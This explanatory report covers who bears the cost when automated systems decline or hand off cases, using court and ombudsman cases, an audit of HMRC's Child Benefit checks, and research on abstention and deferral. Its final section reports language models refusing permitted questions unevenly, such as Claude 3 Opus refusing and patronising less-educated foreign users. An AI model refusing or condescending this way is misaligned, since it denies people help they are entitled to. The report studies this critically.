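# Who Bears the Cost When an AI System Declines, Fails or Hands Off to a Fallback

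## What a fallback is and how its costs are counted

A fallback is another model, another procedure or a person that handles a case after an automated system has declined it or failed. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights uses the word in this sense. For example, a bank whose app cannot match a customer's face to a stored photograph may offer a phone line, and a benefits agency that doubts a claim may ask for documents. The operator, meaning the company or public body that runs the system, chooses the fallback. Some people who reach a fallback were trying to cheat, but others are legitimate users, who are entitled to what they asked for. Somebody has to spend time, money or effort to correct the mistake of declining them.

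Pa Edrissa Manjang had delivered food for Uber Eats in Oxfordshire since November 2019. Couriers could not work without the app, which required them to send selfies that Uber compared with their profile photographs. At 9.13 pm on 30 April 2021, Manjang received an email permanently suspending him for sharing his account. Less than three hours later, he received a message giving a different reason, that he had failed the photo check. He denied sharing his account, said the algorithm looked racist, and asked for a person to compare the pictures. By eleven the next morning, Uber's staff had restated the decision three times and ruled out a phone call. The exchange appears in the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd and Others*, a preliminary judgment in which the judge recorded each side's account without deciding between them.

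Uber gave the tribunal a different account of the cause. It said Manjang had passed all 36 checks in which a computer compared the photographs, but had failed one of the seven done by people, in December 2020. Then, in late April 2021, someone tried four times to log in to his account from places and at times that suggested more than one user, which triggered the suspension. His complaint went to a support team that had no access to the photo records, instead of to the independent review team that should have handled it. A review reopened the account on 16 September, after four and a half months, because the December selfie was no longer available to view and Uber could not confirm the failure. Nobody told him, and twelve days later he filed his claim. When Uber later recovered the selfie, its reviewers thought it was dark but probably showed him.

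The two sides settled in March 2024, about eight months before a 17-day final hearing was due to start. Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), and a couriers' union had helped pay for the case, and Manjang said in the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog* that he could not have brought it without them. Uber responded in BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case* that its check "includes robust human review". But by the company's own account, human reviewers made the original mistake about the photograph, and human error then kept the complaint from reaching the team that could have corrected it. The settlement did not resolve whether the software had also treated him unfairly.

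### Seven steps from decline to repair

The path has seven steps: trigger, interim state, notice, alternative route, wait, second decision and repair. *DRN-5123140*, a 2024 ruling by the Financial Ombudsman Service, covers nearly all of them. A customer identified as Ms J, who had bought a new phone, had complained about Monzo, a British bank.

| Step | What it is | Ms J and Monzo, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
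| Trigger | The system declines the person or fails | 6 March: Monzo restricts the account after a login from an unfamiliar phone |
| Interim state | What the person has or lacks while the case is open | No access to several hundred pounds |
| Notice | What the operator tells the person | A message about a security risk; in May, a letter wrongly stating that she is overdrawn |
| Alternative route | The way into the fallback | A selfie video, to obtain a new PIN |
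| Wait | The time until somebody decides | Weeks of silence after staff pass the case to a specialist team, twice |
| Second decision | A fresh decision on the case | None from Monzo, which drops the matter on 26 June; an ombudsman upholds her complaint in the autumn |
| Repair | The operator carries out the new decision and makes good the loss | £500 in all, plus 8% interest on her balance from 1 May; still no access |

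Ms J tried the selfie video at least four times. When she asked for another way to prove her identity, Monzo's agent told her there was none, although the bank had just accepted a still photograph from her before disclosing her balance. The ombudsman thought Monzo had a valid concern that other people had submitted videos in her name, but he objected that the process gave her no alternative. By his provisional decision in October, she had been without her money for more than seven months.

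The trigger for a fallback has different names in different technologies. A model abstains when it gives no answer because its confidence is below a set threshold. An abstention is called a deferral if the case goes to a named second decision-maker, usually a person. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself. With language models, the usual term is refusal, which means that the model or a filter around it declines a request on policy grounds. The filter is often a safety classifier, a smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as risky. A false refusal is a refusal of something that the operator's own policy allows.

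Two easily confused rates describe how the fallback path ends. The reversal rate is the share of appealed decisions that the operator or an outside body overturns. The completion rate is the share of declined legitimate users who get what they are entitled to through the fallback. A legitimate user who gives up after the first letter lowers the completion rate but does not affect the reversal rate.

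The existence of a fallback doesn't show that the completion rate is high, either. ID.me, an American company that checks identities for state unemployment offices, once insisted that "no legitimate users are ever blocked" because anybody who failed its automated check could join a video call with its staff. It said the wait was then two minutes. Vice's *Facial recognition failures are locking people out of unemployment systems* quotes a claimant in Nevada who said that the system rejected his face three times and locked him out. The company's support chat didn't help, and state employees sent him back to ID.me. This lasted several weeks, until he complained on Twitter and the company contacted him. His account contradicts the claim that no legitimate users are ever blocked, though one case can't refute the claim about waiting times in general.

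### What people pay with

Public administration scholars had terms for these costs before automated checks were common. Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divided the burden of dealing with the state into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Herd and Moynihan's book *Administrative Burden* defines learning costs as those of searching for information about a service. Compliance costs come from meeting its rules and requirements, and psychological costs are the stress, stigma and loss of autonomy involved. These categories apply equally well to dealings with companies. Manjang had to work out which of two stated reasons was the real one (a learning cost), Ms J had to keep filming herself (a compliance cost), and Uber accused Manjang of dishonesty, which he denied (a psychological cost).

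The burden of an automated decline also includes the money a person spends, the privacy they give up, and whatever they go without while they wait. All three occurred in a 2025 scheme run by HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, to find people who were still drawing Child Benefit after moving abroad. The Home Office matched claimants' names against airline records. Where the records suggested a long absence, HMRC stopped the payment at once and wrote asking for proof of residence. HMRC says its staff made each decision to suspend payment, so by its account only the matching was automated.

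HMRC suspended 23,794 claims in this way. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of them, about 14,000 families, as eligible, according to *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. Some families had cancelled a trip, but the airline data recorded only that they intended to fly. Others had flown out of Northern Ireland and come home through Dublin and across the land border. HMRC asked for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a patient summary from the family doctor. For travel to most European countries, it sent claimants an untested 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, and some of them told the press that the demand for bank and medical records was intrusive. HMRC later apologised and backdated the payments, but this could not make up for the weeks in which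 households had managed without the benefit.

### Who pays

The burden falls first on the legitimate user, but others always share it. In the HMRC scheme, a school and a doctor's surgery had to produce documents for each claimant who sent in the full set. A regulator, a union and a tribunal spent money on Manjang's case. Frontline staff also bear some of the burden, often without the means to help. Uber's support team could not see the photographs it was answering questions about, and HMRC's staff took more than 22,500 calls from claimants between August 2025 and February 2026, nearly one for every claim suspended.

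The operator also bears some of the burden, though it can choose how much. Moynihan and colleagues argued that the split of burden between the state and the individual is often a deliberate political choice. At HMRC the split was closer to a staffing decision. In the 2024 pilot, experienced officers checked each match against payroll tax records before contacting anybody, and dropped 12% of the matches because the person plainly had a job in Britain. Those officers were not available for the full scheme, so HMRC used temporary staff, judged the payroll check too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process, after the suspension and the letter. This replaced an hour of an official's work with several hours of a parent's. When HMRC brought the check back in the autumn, it automatically restored 5,327 payments, 22% of all those it had stopped. The later check was looser than the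 pilot's and favoured the claimant, so a few of these people may not have been eligible, but HMRC already held the records that would have spared most of them the suspension.

HMRC was affected too. It stopped opening new enquiries, trained the temporary staff, set up a dedicated phone team, and estimated gross savings of £60 million, down from the £128 million it had first assumed for the year. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about 23 pence for each eligible claimant whose payment it had stopped. To get anything, claimants had to fill in another form and show financial loss or distress, so a low total is to be expected from people who had just dealt with the previous form. HMRC nonetheless cited the low level of complaints and compensation as a favourable sign.

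### A formula for the burden

A simple expression brings these quantities together. For the legitimate users in a group g, the burden per person is

B = d × [t + (1 − f) × L]

Here d is the share of the group that the system declines, t is the average cost of trying the fallback, f is the completion rate, and L is the loss to a person whose case nobody puts right. Everyone the system declines bears t on average, and a fraction 1 − f of them also bears L. Both costs have to be in the same unit, hours or pounds, and t has to include what people go without while they wait. Otherwise, a bank that restored every account after eight months would seem to have cost its customers almost nothing.

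The figures below are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Declined (d) | 2%, or 200 people | 6%, or 600 people |
| Time each spends on the fallback (t) | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Completion rate (f) | 90% | 70% |
| Total time | 200 hours | 1,800 hours |
| People who never get their due | 20 | 180 |

People in group B carry nine times the burden of people in group A because the system declines them more often and their fallback is worse. The ratio is nine for both hours and lost cases, so with these numbers it doesn't depend on L. An auditor who compared only the decline rates would report a threefold gap. If the operator improved its model until both groups had a decline rate of 2%, people in group B would still carry three times the burden. Giving group B the same fallback as group A, without changing the model, would also reduce the gap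 to threefold.

Operators seldom know more than one of the four quantities. Before its scheme began, HMRC estimated that the scheme would affect less than 1% of Child Benefit recipients and that eligible ones would face a "small additional administrational burden". It was right about d, which was roughly two families in a thousand, but it badly misjudged t and afterwards could not give the National Audit Office an average time for restoring a payment. Nobody can calculate f from the scheme's results, because HMRC ended the payments of people who did not reply, and an eligible parent who never answered the letter is presumably counted among the 38% of claims it classed as fraudulent or incorrect. L is substantial for such a parent, because a first child's benefit is about £1,400 a year at 2026–27 rates.

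t and f probably differ between groups, though most of the evidence concerns benefits paperwork in general, not recovery from an automated decline. *The experience of administrative burdens in SNAP and Medicaid* (Roll, Despard and Chun, 2025) develops a measure of learning, compliance and psychological burdens from a survey of 2,511 low-wage American workers. SNAP is the federal food assistance programme, and Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes. The study focuses on people who receive these benefits and leaves out anyone who gave up before getting them, so surveys of this kind probably understate the problem.

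The kind of burden people report varies by race, and the more disadvantaged group does not always report more. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Experiencing Administrative Burdens in Public Benefit Programs*, a research brief on the same two programmes, found that White adults reported higher learning and compliance burdens, while Black adults more often reported discrimination by staff. Income seems to matter more than it used to. *Fewer Burdens but Greater Inequality?* argues that burdens have fallen in most targeted American programmes over thirty years while inequality in who faces them has grown, partly because delivering benefits through the tax system makes more work for poor households than for rich ones.

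Disability can push t up without limit. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5701257* concerns a Barclays customer who could not speak on the phone. The bank blocked his access to his account and later warned that it would close it for inactivity. In *DRN-5819780*, from the same service, Lloyds would normally have lifted a block only if the customer came to a branch, which she could not do. Lloyds eventually made an exception and paid her £540, after dropped calls, failed callbacks and questions she felt cast doubt on her honesty. The ombudsman did not fault the branch rule itself, because it applied to every customer, but t can still vary widely between customers under the same rule.

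### Why answering everything is no cure

An operator could reduce d to zero by accepting every claim and answering every question. The errors would remain, and people would find them later or not at all. Child Benefit worked roughly this way before HMRC used the travel data. After a first award, HMRC might have no contact with a family until the child turned 16. It estimated overpayments from fraud and error at £270 million in 2024–25. In the pilot, 61% of the enquiries it opened were about people who turned out to be ineligible.

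Undetected errors harm legitimate users too, and a wrong answer given with confidence triggers no notice and no alternative route. The White House cited a patient whom doctors refused pain medication because hospital software had mixed up her records with her dog's. She traced the mistake herself, and the doctors were still afraid to override the system. As many as 12,000 Americans a year lose their Social Security and Medicare payments because the authorities have wrongly recorded them as dead, according to Kiplinger's *What Happens When Social Security Thinks You're Dead?*

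Whether a decline is better for the user than a guess therefore depends on the fallback. Suppose a model would be wrong on a share e of the cases it now declines, and an undetected error loses a person L hours, the same as a decline that nobody repairs. Answering then loses the person e × L hours on average, and declining loses them t + (1 − f) × L. Declining is better only if e is greater than (1 − f) + t/L. With L at 40 hours in the invented example, the break-even error rate is 12.5% for group A and 37.5% for group B. If the model would be wrong on a quarter of these cases, declining is better for people in group A, but guessing is better for people in group B.

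## How a model decides to abstain, and which groups it abstains on

Nobody knows whether a model's chance of error on a single case exceeds the break-even rate, so the model relies on a confidence score. In the standard method, selective classification, the model gives each possible answer a probability and picks the most likely one. It converts that probability into a confidence score and answers only if the score reaches the operator's threshold. The operator then checks coverage, which is the share of cases the model answers, and accuracy on those cases. A higher threshold lowers coverage and usually raises average accuracy, because models tend to be right more often when their confidence is high.

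Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested whether every group shares in that gain. They used five datasets of celebrity photographs, bird photographs, chest X-rays, online comments and pairs of sentences. Each dataset contains a misleading shortcut. In the X-rays, for example, the model has to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, including some who have not yet been diagnosed.

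Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy when the model answers everything, did less well. On the sentence pairs, halving coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. On the birds, X-rays and comments, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others, and on the celebrity photographs it fell. Jones and colleagues also compared each model with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread its abstentions without regard to group. The real models did substantially worse on the worst group.

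### Why abstaining can lower a group's accuracy

The explanation is the margin, which is the confidence score made positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. With a threshold of 1, the model abstains on every case whose margin is between −1 and 1. It answers correctly when the margin is above 1 and incorrectly when it is below −1. The table shows the results for three invented groups whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

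| | Group A (mean 1) | Group B (mean 0.25) | Group C (mean −0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the model answers everyone | 84% | 60% | 40% |
| Coverage at a threshold of 1 | 52% | 33% | 33% |
| Accuracy on the kept cases | 96% | 68% | 32% |
| Share of right answers withheld | 41% | 62% | 74% |
| Share of wrong answers withheld | 86% | 74% | 62% |

In group A, abstention removes most of the wrong answers and fewer than half of the right ones. In group C, it removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Two-thirds of group C go to the fallback, so the model answers only the remaining third, with 32% accuracy, compared with 40% for the whole group without abstention.

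Jones and colleagues proved that raising the threshold steadily improves a group's accuracy if the model is right at least half the time when it answers everything, and steadily worsens it otherwise. The proof covers symmetric margin distributions that are "left-log-concave", which means that the logarithm of the cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean, as it is for the normal distribution. A group that starts above one half can still fall further behind another group. Group B gains 8 points, but its gap with group A widens from 24 points to 27.

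A model can be right less than half the time on a yes-or-no question in some groups, because the groups in these experiments combine an attribute with the true answer, such as men who are blond. A model that has learned that few men are blond will misclassify many blond men while doing well on men as a whole. The people most at risk are therefore the exceptions within a demographic group, and an auditor who sorted results only by sex could miss them.

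As a remedy, Jones and colleagues trained models with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. These models had similar accuracy across groups before abstaining, and abstention then improved accuracy for the worst group nearly as fast as it would with the imaginary group-blind model. The method needs group labels for the training data, which operators often lack.

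Without such training, abstention seems a poor way to improve fairness. The benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that abstention reduced the overall error rate without making outcomes more balanced between demographic groups. Methods that never abstained scored best on five of the benchmark's six fairness measures.

### A score that means the same for everyone

A common confidence score for a yes-or-no model is ½ log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to its answer. A score of 1 means the model gives its answer an 88% chance of being right. In the invented example, answers with that score are right 88% of the time in group A, 62% in group B and 38% in group C, so a single threshold on this score sets a different standard of accuracy for each group.

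The sufficiency criterion rules this out. It requires that, once the score is known, a person's group adds no further information about the true answer:

P(Y = 1 | score, group a) = P(Y = 1 | score, group b)

In *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* (2021), Bu, Lee and colleagues proved that if a score is accurate in this sense within every group, raising the threshold improves every group's accuracy. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) has a matching proof for models that predict quantities.

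To approach sufficiency, Bu and colleagues fitted a separate predictor for each group on top of shared features, then penalised the features whenever a person's own group predictor did better than one picked at random. Their main measure was the gap between groups in precision, the share of positive predictions that are right, added up over all levels of coverage. On census data from which they had removed nearly all the high earners of one sex, the gap fell from 0.220 to 0.021, compared with 0.116 for group DRO. Overall accuracy, also added up over all levels of coverage, fell from 0.931 to 0.887. On the other three datasets, the gap narrowed and accuracy rose.

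Sufficiency guarantees that each group's accuracy rises, but it does not control how many people in each group the model abstains on. If an operator corrected group B's scores without otherwise improving the model, and still required an 88% chance of being right, the model would answer about one person in 10,000. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) identifies a similar problem in existing methods, where abstention based on confidence affects small subgroups most.

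Separate thresholds for each group give the operator more control. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) notes that one threshold for everyone typically cannot satisfy the usual fairness criteria. In the method from *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021), the operator sets each group's abstention rate, and the algorithm equalises the share of positive answers among the cases it keeps. An operator could deliberately send more members of a disadvantaged group to human review, but this helps them only if the reviewers are accurate and fair, which the method assumes.

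Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, have the model reject predictions that look unfair as well as uncertain ones. This reduced the differences between groups among the people whose cases the model still decided. Outcomes for everyone else depend on whoever or whatever handles the rejected cases.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, bring the second decision-maker into the training. In ordinary abstention the model pays a fixed penalty for each case it passes on, whoever receives it. Under learning to defer, the penalty depends on how well the second decision-maker would handle that particular case. The model minimises

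Loss = Σ [(1 − s) × ℓ(model) + s × (ℓ(second) + γ)]

The sum runs over all cases. The switch s is 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers, ℓ is the loss from a wrong or poor prediction, and γ is a fixed penalty for deferring. If the second decision-maker performs equally well on every case, ℓ(second) is a constant and the formula reduces to the one for ordinary abstention.

The difference matters when the model and the person do badly on the same cases. Madras and colleagues give the example of a skin-cancer model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Ordinary abstention sends those cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer. The same reasoning applies when the second decision-maker is prejudiced. Madras and colleagues add a term that penalises differences between groups in the whole system's error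 rates, so a model can learn to defer less often on a group that the second decision-maker treats badly.

They tested this on records of American defendants and on health-insurance data, using three simulated decision-makers. One was accurate but indifferent to fairness, another was heavily biased, and the third was erratic because they had reversed 30% of its decisions about younger defendants or male patients. With the biased decision-maker, the model deferred at different rates for the two groups, which offset some of the bias. With the erratic one, it deferred less often on the people that decision-maker handled badly, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the decision-maker alone. Accuracy for the worst-off subgroup also rose.

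The simulation's stand-in for a judge had information that no real judge has about which defendants would go on to reoffend violently. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) list further obstacles in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*. Training requires a human decision on every case in the data, but a team of fraud analysts might review only the hardest 5%. The method also doesn't account for how many cases people can handle, so it would send everything to the best analyst. In lending and fraud detection, the true outcome is often unknown. For example, nobody learns whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid.

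The formula accounts for the quality of the second decision, but it uses the same γ for everyone, so training penalizes a deferral equally whether the person waits an hour or a month. An operator with figures for each group could replace γ with t from the burden formula, and the model would then learn to defer less where the fallback is slow.

### What a deferral costs the person

Canetti, Cohen and colleagues (2019) point out in *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* that a deferral can harm someone even if the final decision is right. A defendant may stay in jail while the court arranges another hearing, and a patient may have to undergo invasive and expensive tests. A delayed loan may hurt poorer applicants most, including those very likely to repay.

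Mathematical results from Canetti and colleagues show how easily this burden can be overlooked. Earlier work had proved that if the underlying rates differ between groups, a risk score generally cannot have equal error rates across groups and also make equally reliable predictions for each. Canetti and colleagues showed that a model can do both on the cases it decides if it may defer the rest. They tested this on data from 5,278 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, who had received scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending.

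Equalising all four measures meant deferring about a quarter of the decisions if the deferrals fell only on white defendants or on equal shares of both groups. If they fell only on Black defendants, it meant deferring about 36% of all decisions, or roughly 60% of the Black defendants. The method deferred most heavily at the extremes of the scale, where the score was fairly certain, because its purpose was to make the two groups' distributions match. Many of the deferred defendants were therefore not borderline cases. A defendant with a very low risk score might wait for another hearing so that the statistics for everyone else would be equal across the two groups. The researchers caution that equality among the cases that were not deferred guarantees nothing about the process as a whole.

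A simpler version set an upper and a lower threshold for each group and deferred only the uncertain cases between them, which were fewer than 20% of decisions. It equalised the reliability of positive and negative predictions, but the resulting classifier was much stricter towards Black defendants.

### Two tracks under British law

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines systems in which the model advises and a person always makes the final decision. Under selective abstention, that person sees the model's prediction only when its confidence is high. Models tend to be less certain about groups that are scarce in their training data, so members of those groups more often get an unaided human decision. In lending, that can mean a longer wait and an outcome that depends more on the individual loan officer.

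Sargeant and colleagues instead favour selective friction. The official always sees the prediction, and when confidence is low it comes with a warning, which they compare to a yellow flag. All cases go through the same process. They reasoned through hypothetical cases and ran no experiments on data. The 2025 version of the paper used consumer credit and content moderation, and a later version replaced content moderation with predictions of reoffending.

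For each case, the paper considers what happens when an official follows or overrides an uncertain prediction. An official who follows an unfavourable prediction despite the flag may pass on the model's bias. The paper's main concern is that an official will override a favourable prediction, for instance by refusing a loan that the model would have granted. If officials do this more often to minority applicants, the flag harms the people it should protect. The paper cites evidence that most human overrides are no better than random or favour already advantaged groups.

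Their legal argument rests mainly on the Equality Act 2010. They think a claim of direct discrimination would probably fail, because a model's uncertainty is too loosely connected to race or sex to count as a stand-in for either. They consider a claim of indirect discrimination more plausible. A claimant would identify the abstention rule as a practice that applies to everyone, and show that it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage by diverting its members to a less consistent process. The operator would then have to prove that the rule was a proportionate way to reduce errors, which would be difficult when less harmful options exist. In the 2025 version they called abstention "not a lawful solution", but in the later one they say only that the operator would have a substantial case to prove.

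Public bodies have an additional duty to look for such effects. In a facial recognition case, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken this duty by failing to investigate whether its software was biased. The court did not require proof that the software was biased.

The two versions of the argument are in tension over separate thresholds for each group. The later one includes them among the less discriminatory options. According to the earlier one, explicitly treating groups differently may itself be direct discrimination, for which British law allows almost no justification. An operator in Britain that adopted this remedy from the technical literature could therefore face a more serious claim than the one it was trying to avoid.

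Friction also has a legal drawback. Since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, British firms may fully automate most decisions if they offer safeguards, including a human review and a way to contest the result. These safeguards are not required if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision. A firm could claim that the official who saw the yellow flag was meaningfully involved, even if that official nearly always agreed with the model, and the applicant might lose the right to a proper review. Sargeant and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest that officials record their reasons. They prefer friction on legal and design grounds, and leave open whether it improves decisions.

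### A case of uneven abstention that may be fair

Models do not always abstain on the groups one would expect. In *Knowing When to Defer*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) studied models that predict whether a pupil will answer the next mathematics question correctly, using data from Eedi, an online learning platform. They ran each prediction 100 times with random parts of the model switched off, and had the models abstain on the 20% of predictions that varied most. Accuracy rose by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points from about 72%.

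The abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. The quarter of pupils with the weakest results had the lowest rate, at 16–17%. The rate varied more by age, from 15–18% in Years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in Years 9 to 11. Mitton and colleagues argue that this is not unfair, because older pupils get harder questions and the model defers no group's work more often than its difficulty warrants.

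The study's own measurements give this defence little support, though it is reasonable in principle. A model that abstained equally often on easy and hard work would have to give poor answers about the hard work or withhold good ones about the easy work. In the study, however, question difficulty accounted for at most 1.5% of the variation in the uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Total uncertainty was often lower on hard questions, according to the study, because the model could confidently predict that the pupil would fail. Something else about older pupils may be responsible.

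Given that finding, the low abstention rate for weak pupils does not benefit them if the model keeps their cases because it is sure they will fail. The authors warn that confident predictions of failure about particular pupils could have harmful consequences.

### Three tests of fairness that conflict

These disputes involve three ideas of what should be equal across groups: the abstention rate, the accuracy on the kept cases, or the final burden. To see how much these differ, suppose everyone in groups A and B is entitled to what they ask for, and a person loses 40 hours to a wrong answer because nobody corrects it. Each group has the same fallback as in the earlier invented example, so a person loses an average of 5 hours to an abstention in group A and 15 in group B. Group A's threshold stays at 1 throughout.

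| Rule for group B | Abstention rate, A / B | Accuracy on kept cases, A / B | Burden per person in hours, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold as group A | 48% / 67% | 96% / 68% | 3.3 / 14.2 |
| Equal abstention | 48% / 48% | 96% / 65% | 3.3 / 14.4 |
| Equal accuracy | 48% / nearly 100% | 96% / 96% | 3.3 / 15.0 |
| Equal burden, with a better fallback for B | 48% / 100% | 96% / no kept cases | 3.3 / 3.3 |

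Equalizing abstention rates requires a lower threshold for group B, which lets through more wrong answers and slightly raises the burden. Equalizing accuracy requires a threshold so high that nearly everyone in group B goes to the slow fallback. Either rule would satisfy an auditor who checked only the matching column, but both leave people in group B worse off than if the operator had done nothing.

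No pair of thresholds can equalise the burden, because group A would bear at most 6.3 hours, if the model answered everyone, and group B would bear at least 14.2. Even a fallback that took no time would not be enough at a threshold of 1, since undetected errors alone take 4.2 hours per person in group B. The operator has to improve the model or, as in the last row, send everyone in group B to a fallback that takes them 3.3 hours instead of 15, which produces the most unequal abstention rates in the table.

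An operator can check abstention rates from its own logs, without knowing which answers were right. Accuracy deserves more weight where a mistake is hard to undo, as with a prison sentence. Of the three tests, only the final burden accounts for what happens after the model abstains, but measuring it requires data on the fallback that operators seldom collect. On the mathematics platform, the gap between year groups would be nearly harmless by this test if the fallback is an easier question, but more serious if older pupils have to wait for a teacher.

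## Whose requests language models refuse

Unlike an abstention, a language model's refusal does not depend on how confident the model is of the answer. The rate of false refusals is d in the burden formula. Studies of whether this rate is uneven often mix three questions: whether refusal depends on who asks, on whom the request is about, or on the language of the request.

| Question | What researchers vary | Who bears the cost of a refusal |
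|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | A stated profile of the user, or the dialect of the request | The user |
| Whom is it about? | The group that the request names or pictures | The user if the request is harmless; no legitimate user if it is harmful |
| Which language? | A translation of the same request | People who write in that language |

Whether a model refuses a request can depend on both who is speaking and who the target is. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) used requests for humour that stated the identities of both the speaker and the target, then swapped them. Refusals showed an asymmetry of 32.7% between a White speaker with a Black target and the reverse when GPT-4o judged which responses were refusals, and 37.8% when Llama 3 did. A test that changed only the speaker or only the target would not have measured the effect of the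 combination.

### How the tests work

The simplest test puts a profile of the user, such as a sentence or short biography, before an otherwise unchanged question. This shows precisely how a model reacts to those words, but it is weaker evidence of how the model treats real people, because few users state their race or schooling before asking something, and real groups also differ in what they ask and how they write. Profiles are more realistic for services with a memory. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, point out that ChatGPT stores facts about its users and tailors later conversations to them.

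With a persona prompt, the model is told to answer as a member of some group or asked how such a person would answer. This is weak evidence about who gets refused, because the prompt gives no information about the user. Rewriting requests in a dialect is closer to ordinary use, since people reveal their background through grammar and spelling, but researchers usually have to write the dialect text themselves. Translating requests changes the most, because a poor translation can alter what is being asked as well as the language.

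Measured refusal rates depend on the scoring method as well as the prompts. Many studies search the responses for phrases such as "I cannot", while others have a second language model judge whether the user got an answer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared the two methods on 7,664 prompts. The phrase search put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8% and Claude Opus 5's at 7.0%, while a pair of judge models put them at 20.9% and 11.5%. GPT-5 mini often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers, while Opus 5 declines in conversational language that the search misses. As a result, the gap between the two models was about 26 points with the phrase search and 9 with the judge models.

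### Who asks

Poole-Dayan and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3 8B about 1,800 multiple-choice questions on science and common misconceptions, with and without a biography of the user. Claude refused almost 11% of the time when the biography described a foreign user with little education and limited English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 refused these users 0.03% of the time and Llama 3 refused them 1.83% of the time, both slightly less often than with no biography.

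Claude's refusals could also be insulting. The researchers found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of its responses to less educated users, against less than 1% for highly educated ones. One reply told the user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude refused to answer questions for these users that it answered correctly for others. With less educated users from Iran or Russia, it avoided subjects including anatomy, women's health and nuclear power. The study tested a model from 2024, and the researchers acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

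Later work suggests that the choice of model affects refusals far more than the identity in the prompt. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, tested 15 personas on 16 open-weight models. The prompts asked, for example, whether a Muslim person would classify a text as offensive. The model accounted for most of the variation in refusals, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time, while the newer Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1% of the time. Alibaba's newer Qwen models also had refusal rates close to zero. Among Google's Gemma models, the newer one refused more often, with a rate of 13% for Gemma 2 9B compared with 0.2% for Gemma 7B.

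Personas still made some difference. The Black persona had the highest average refusal rate, at 14.67%, followed by the White persona at 12.34%. The rate for "a man" was 4.32%. The models were more likely reacting cautiously to any mention of race than penalising disadvantaged groups, since the White persona ranked so high. The study identified refusals by matching their opening words and did not check the results against human readers.

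In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested the effect of what users state about themselves separately from the effect of how they write. They asked two open-weight models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 VL 8B, to complete Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics. Some prompts began with a profile such as "I'm Black Male and a Sales Executive". Others had no profile but gave the instruction in African American Vernacular English or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the profile said the user was Black than when it said the user was White. For dialect prompts, the paper's statistical model estimated that Gemma's probability of refusal was near zero.

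Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", but their raw counts support a narrower claim. They report 1,743 refusals, of which only 38 cited a policy. The other 1,705 were evasions, mostly requests to "provide the full prompt". Each version of the test had about 2,200 prompts, which gives these rates of evasion:

| Version of the prompt | Evasions | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Black profile | 630 | 29% |
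| White and Singaporean profiles together | 848 | 19% |
| African American Vernacular English, no profile | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no profile | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish, no profile | 16 | 1% |

Stating any profile raised the evasion rate several times, and stating that the user was Black raised it most. Writing in African American Vernacular English did not lower the rate below that for standard English, so most of the apparent benefit of dialect comes from leaving out the profile. Only Singlish had a lower rate than standard English. The dialect was synthetic and appeared only in the instruction. The user has to send one more message after an evasion of this kind, which is a small burden, and the evasion looks more like a misunderstanding than a safety rule. The burden still fell unevenly, because Gemma completed many of the same sentences under one profile and evaded them under another.

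A user's stated profile can also change the answer a model gives, which a count of refusals does not record. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, put political survey questions to ten models with 2,700 invented user profiles. The models' answers shifted towards the user's stated ideology, which had a much larger effect than the user's race, gender, age or education.

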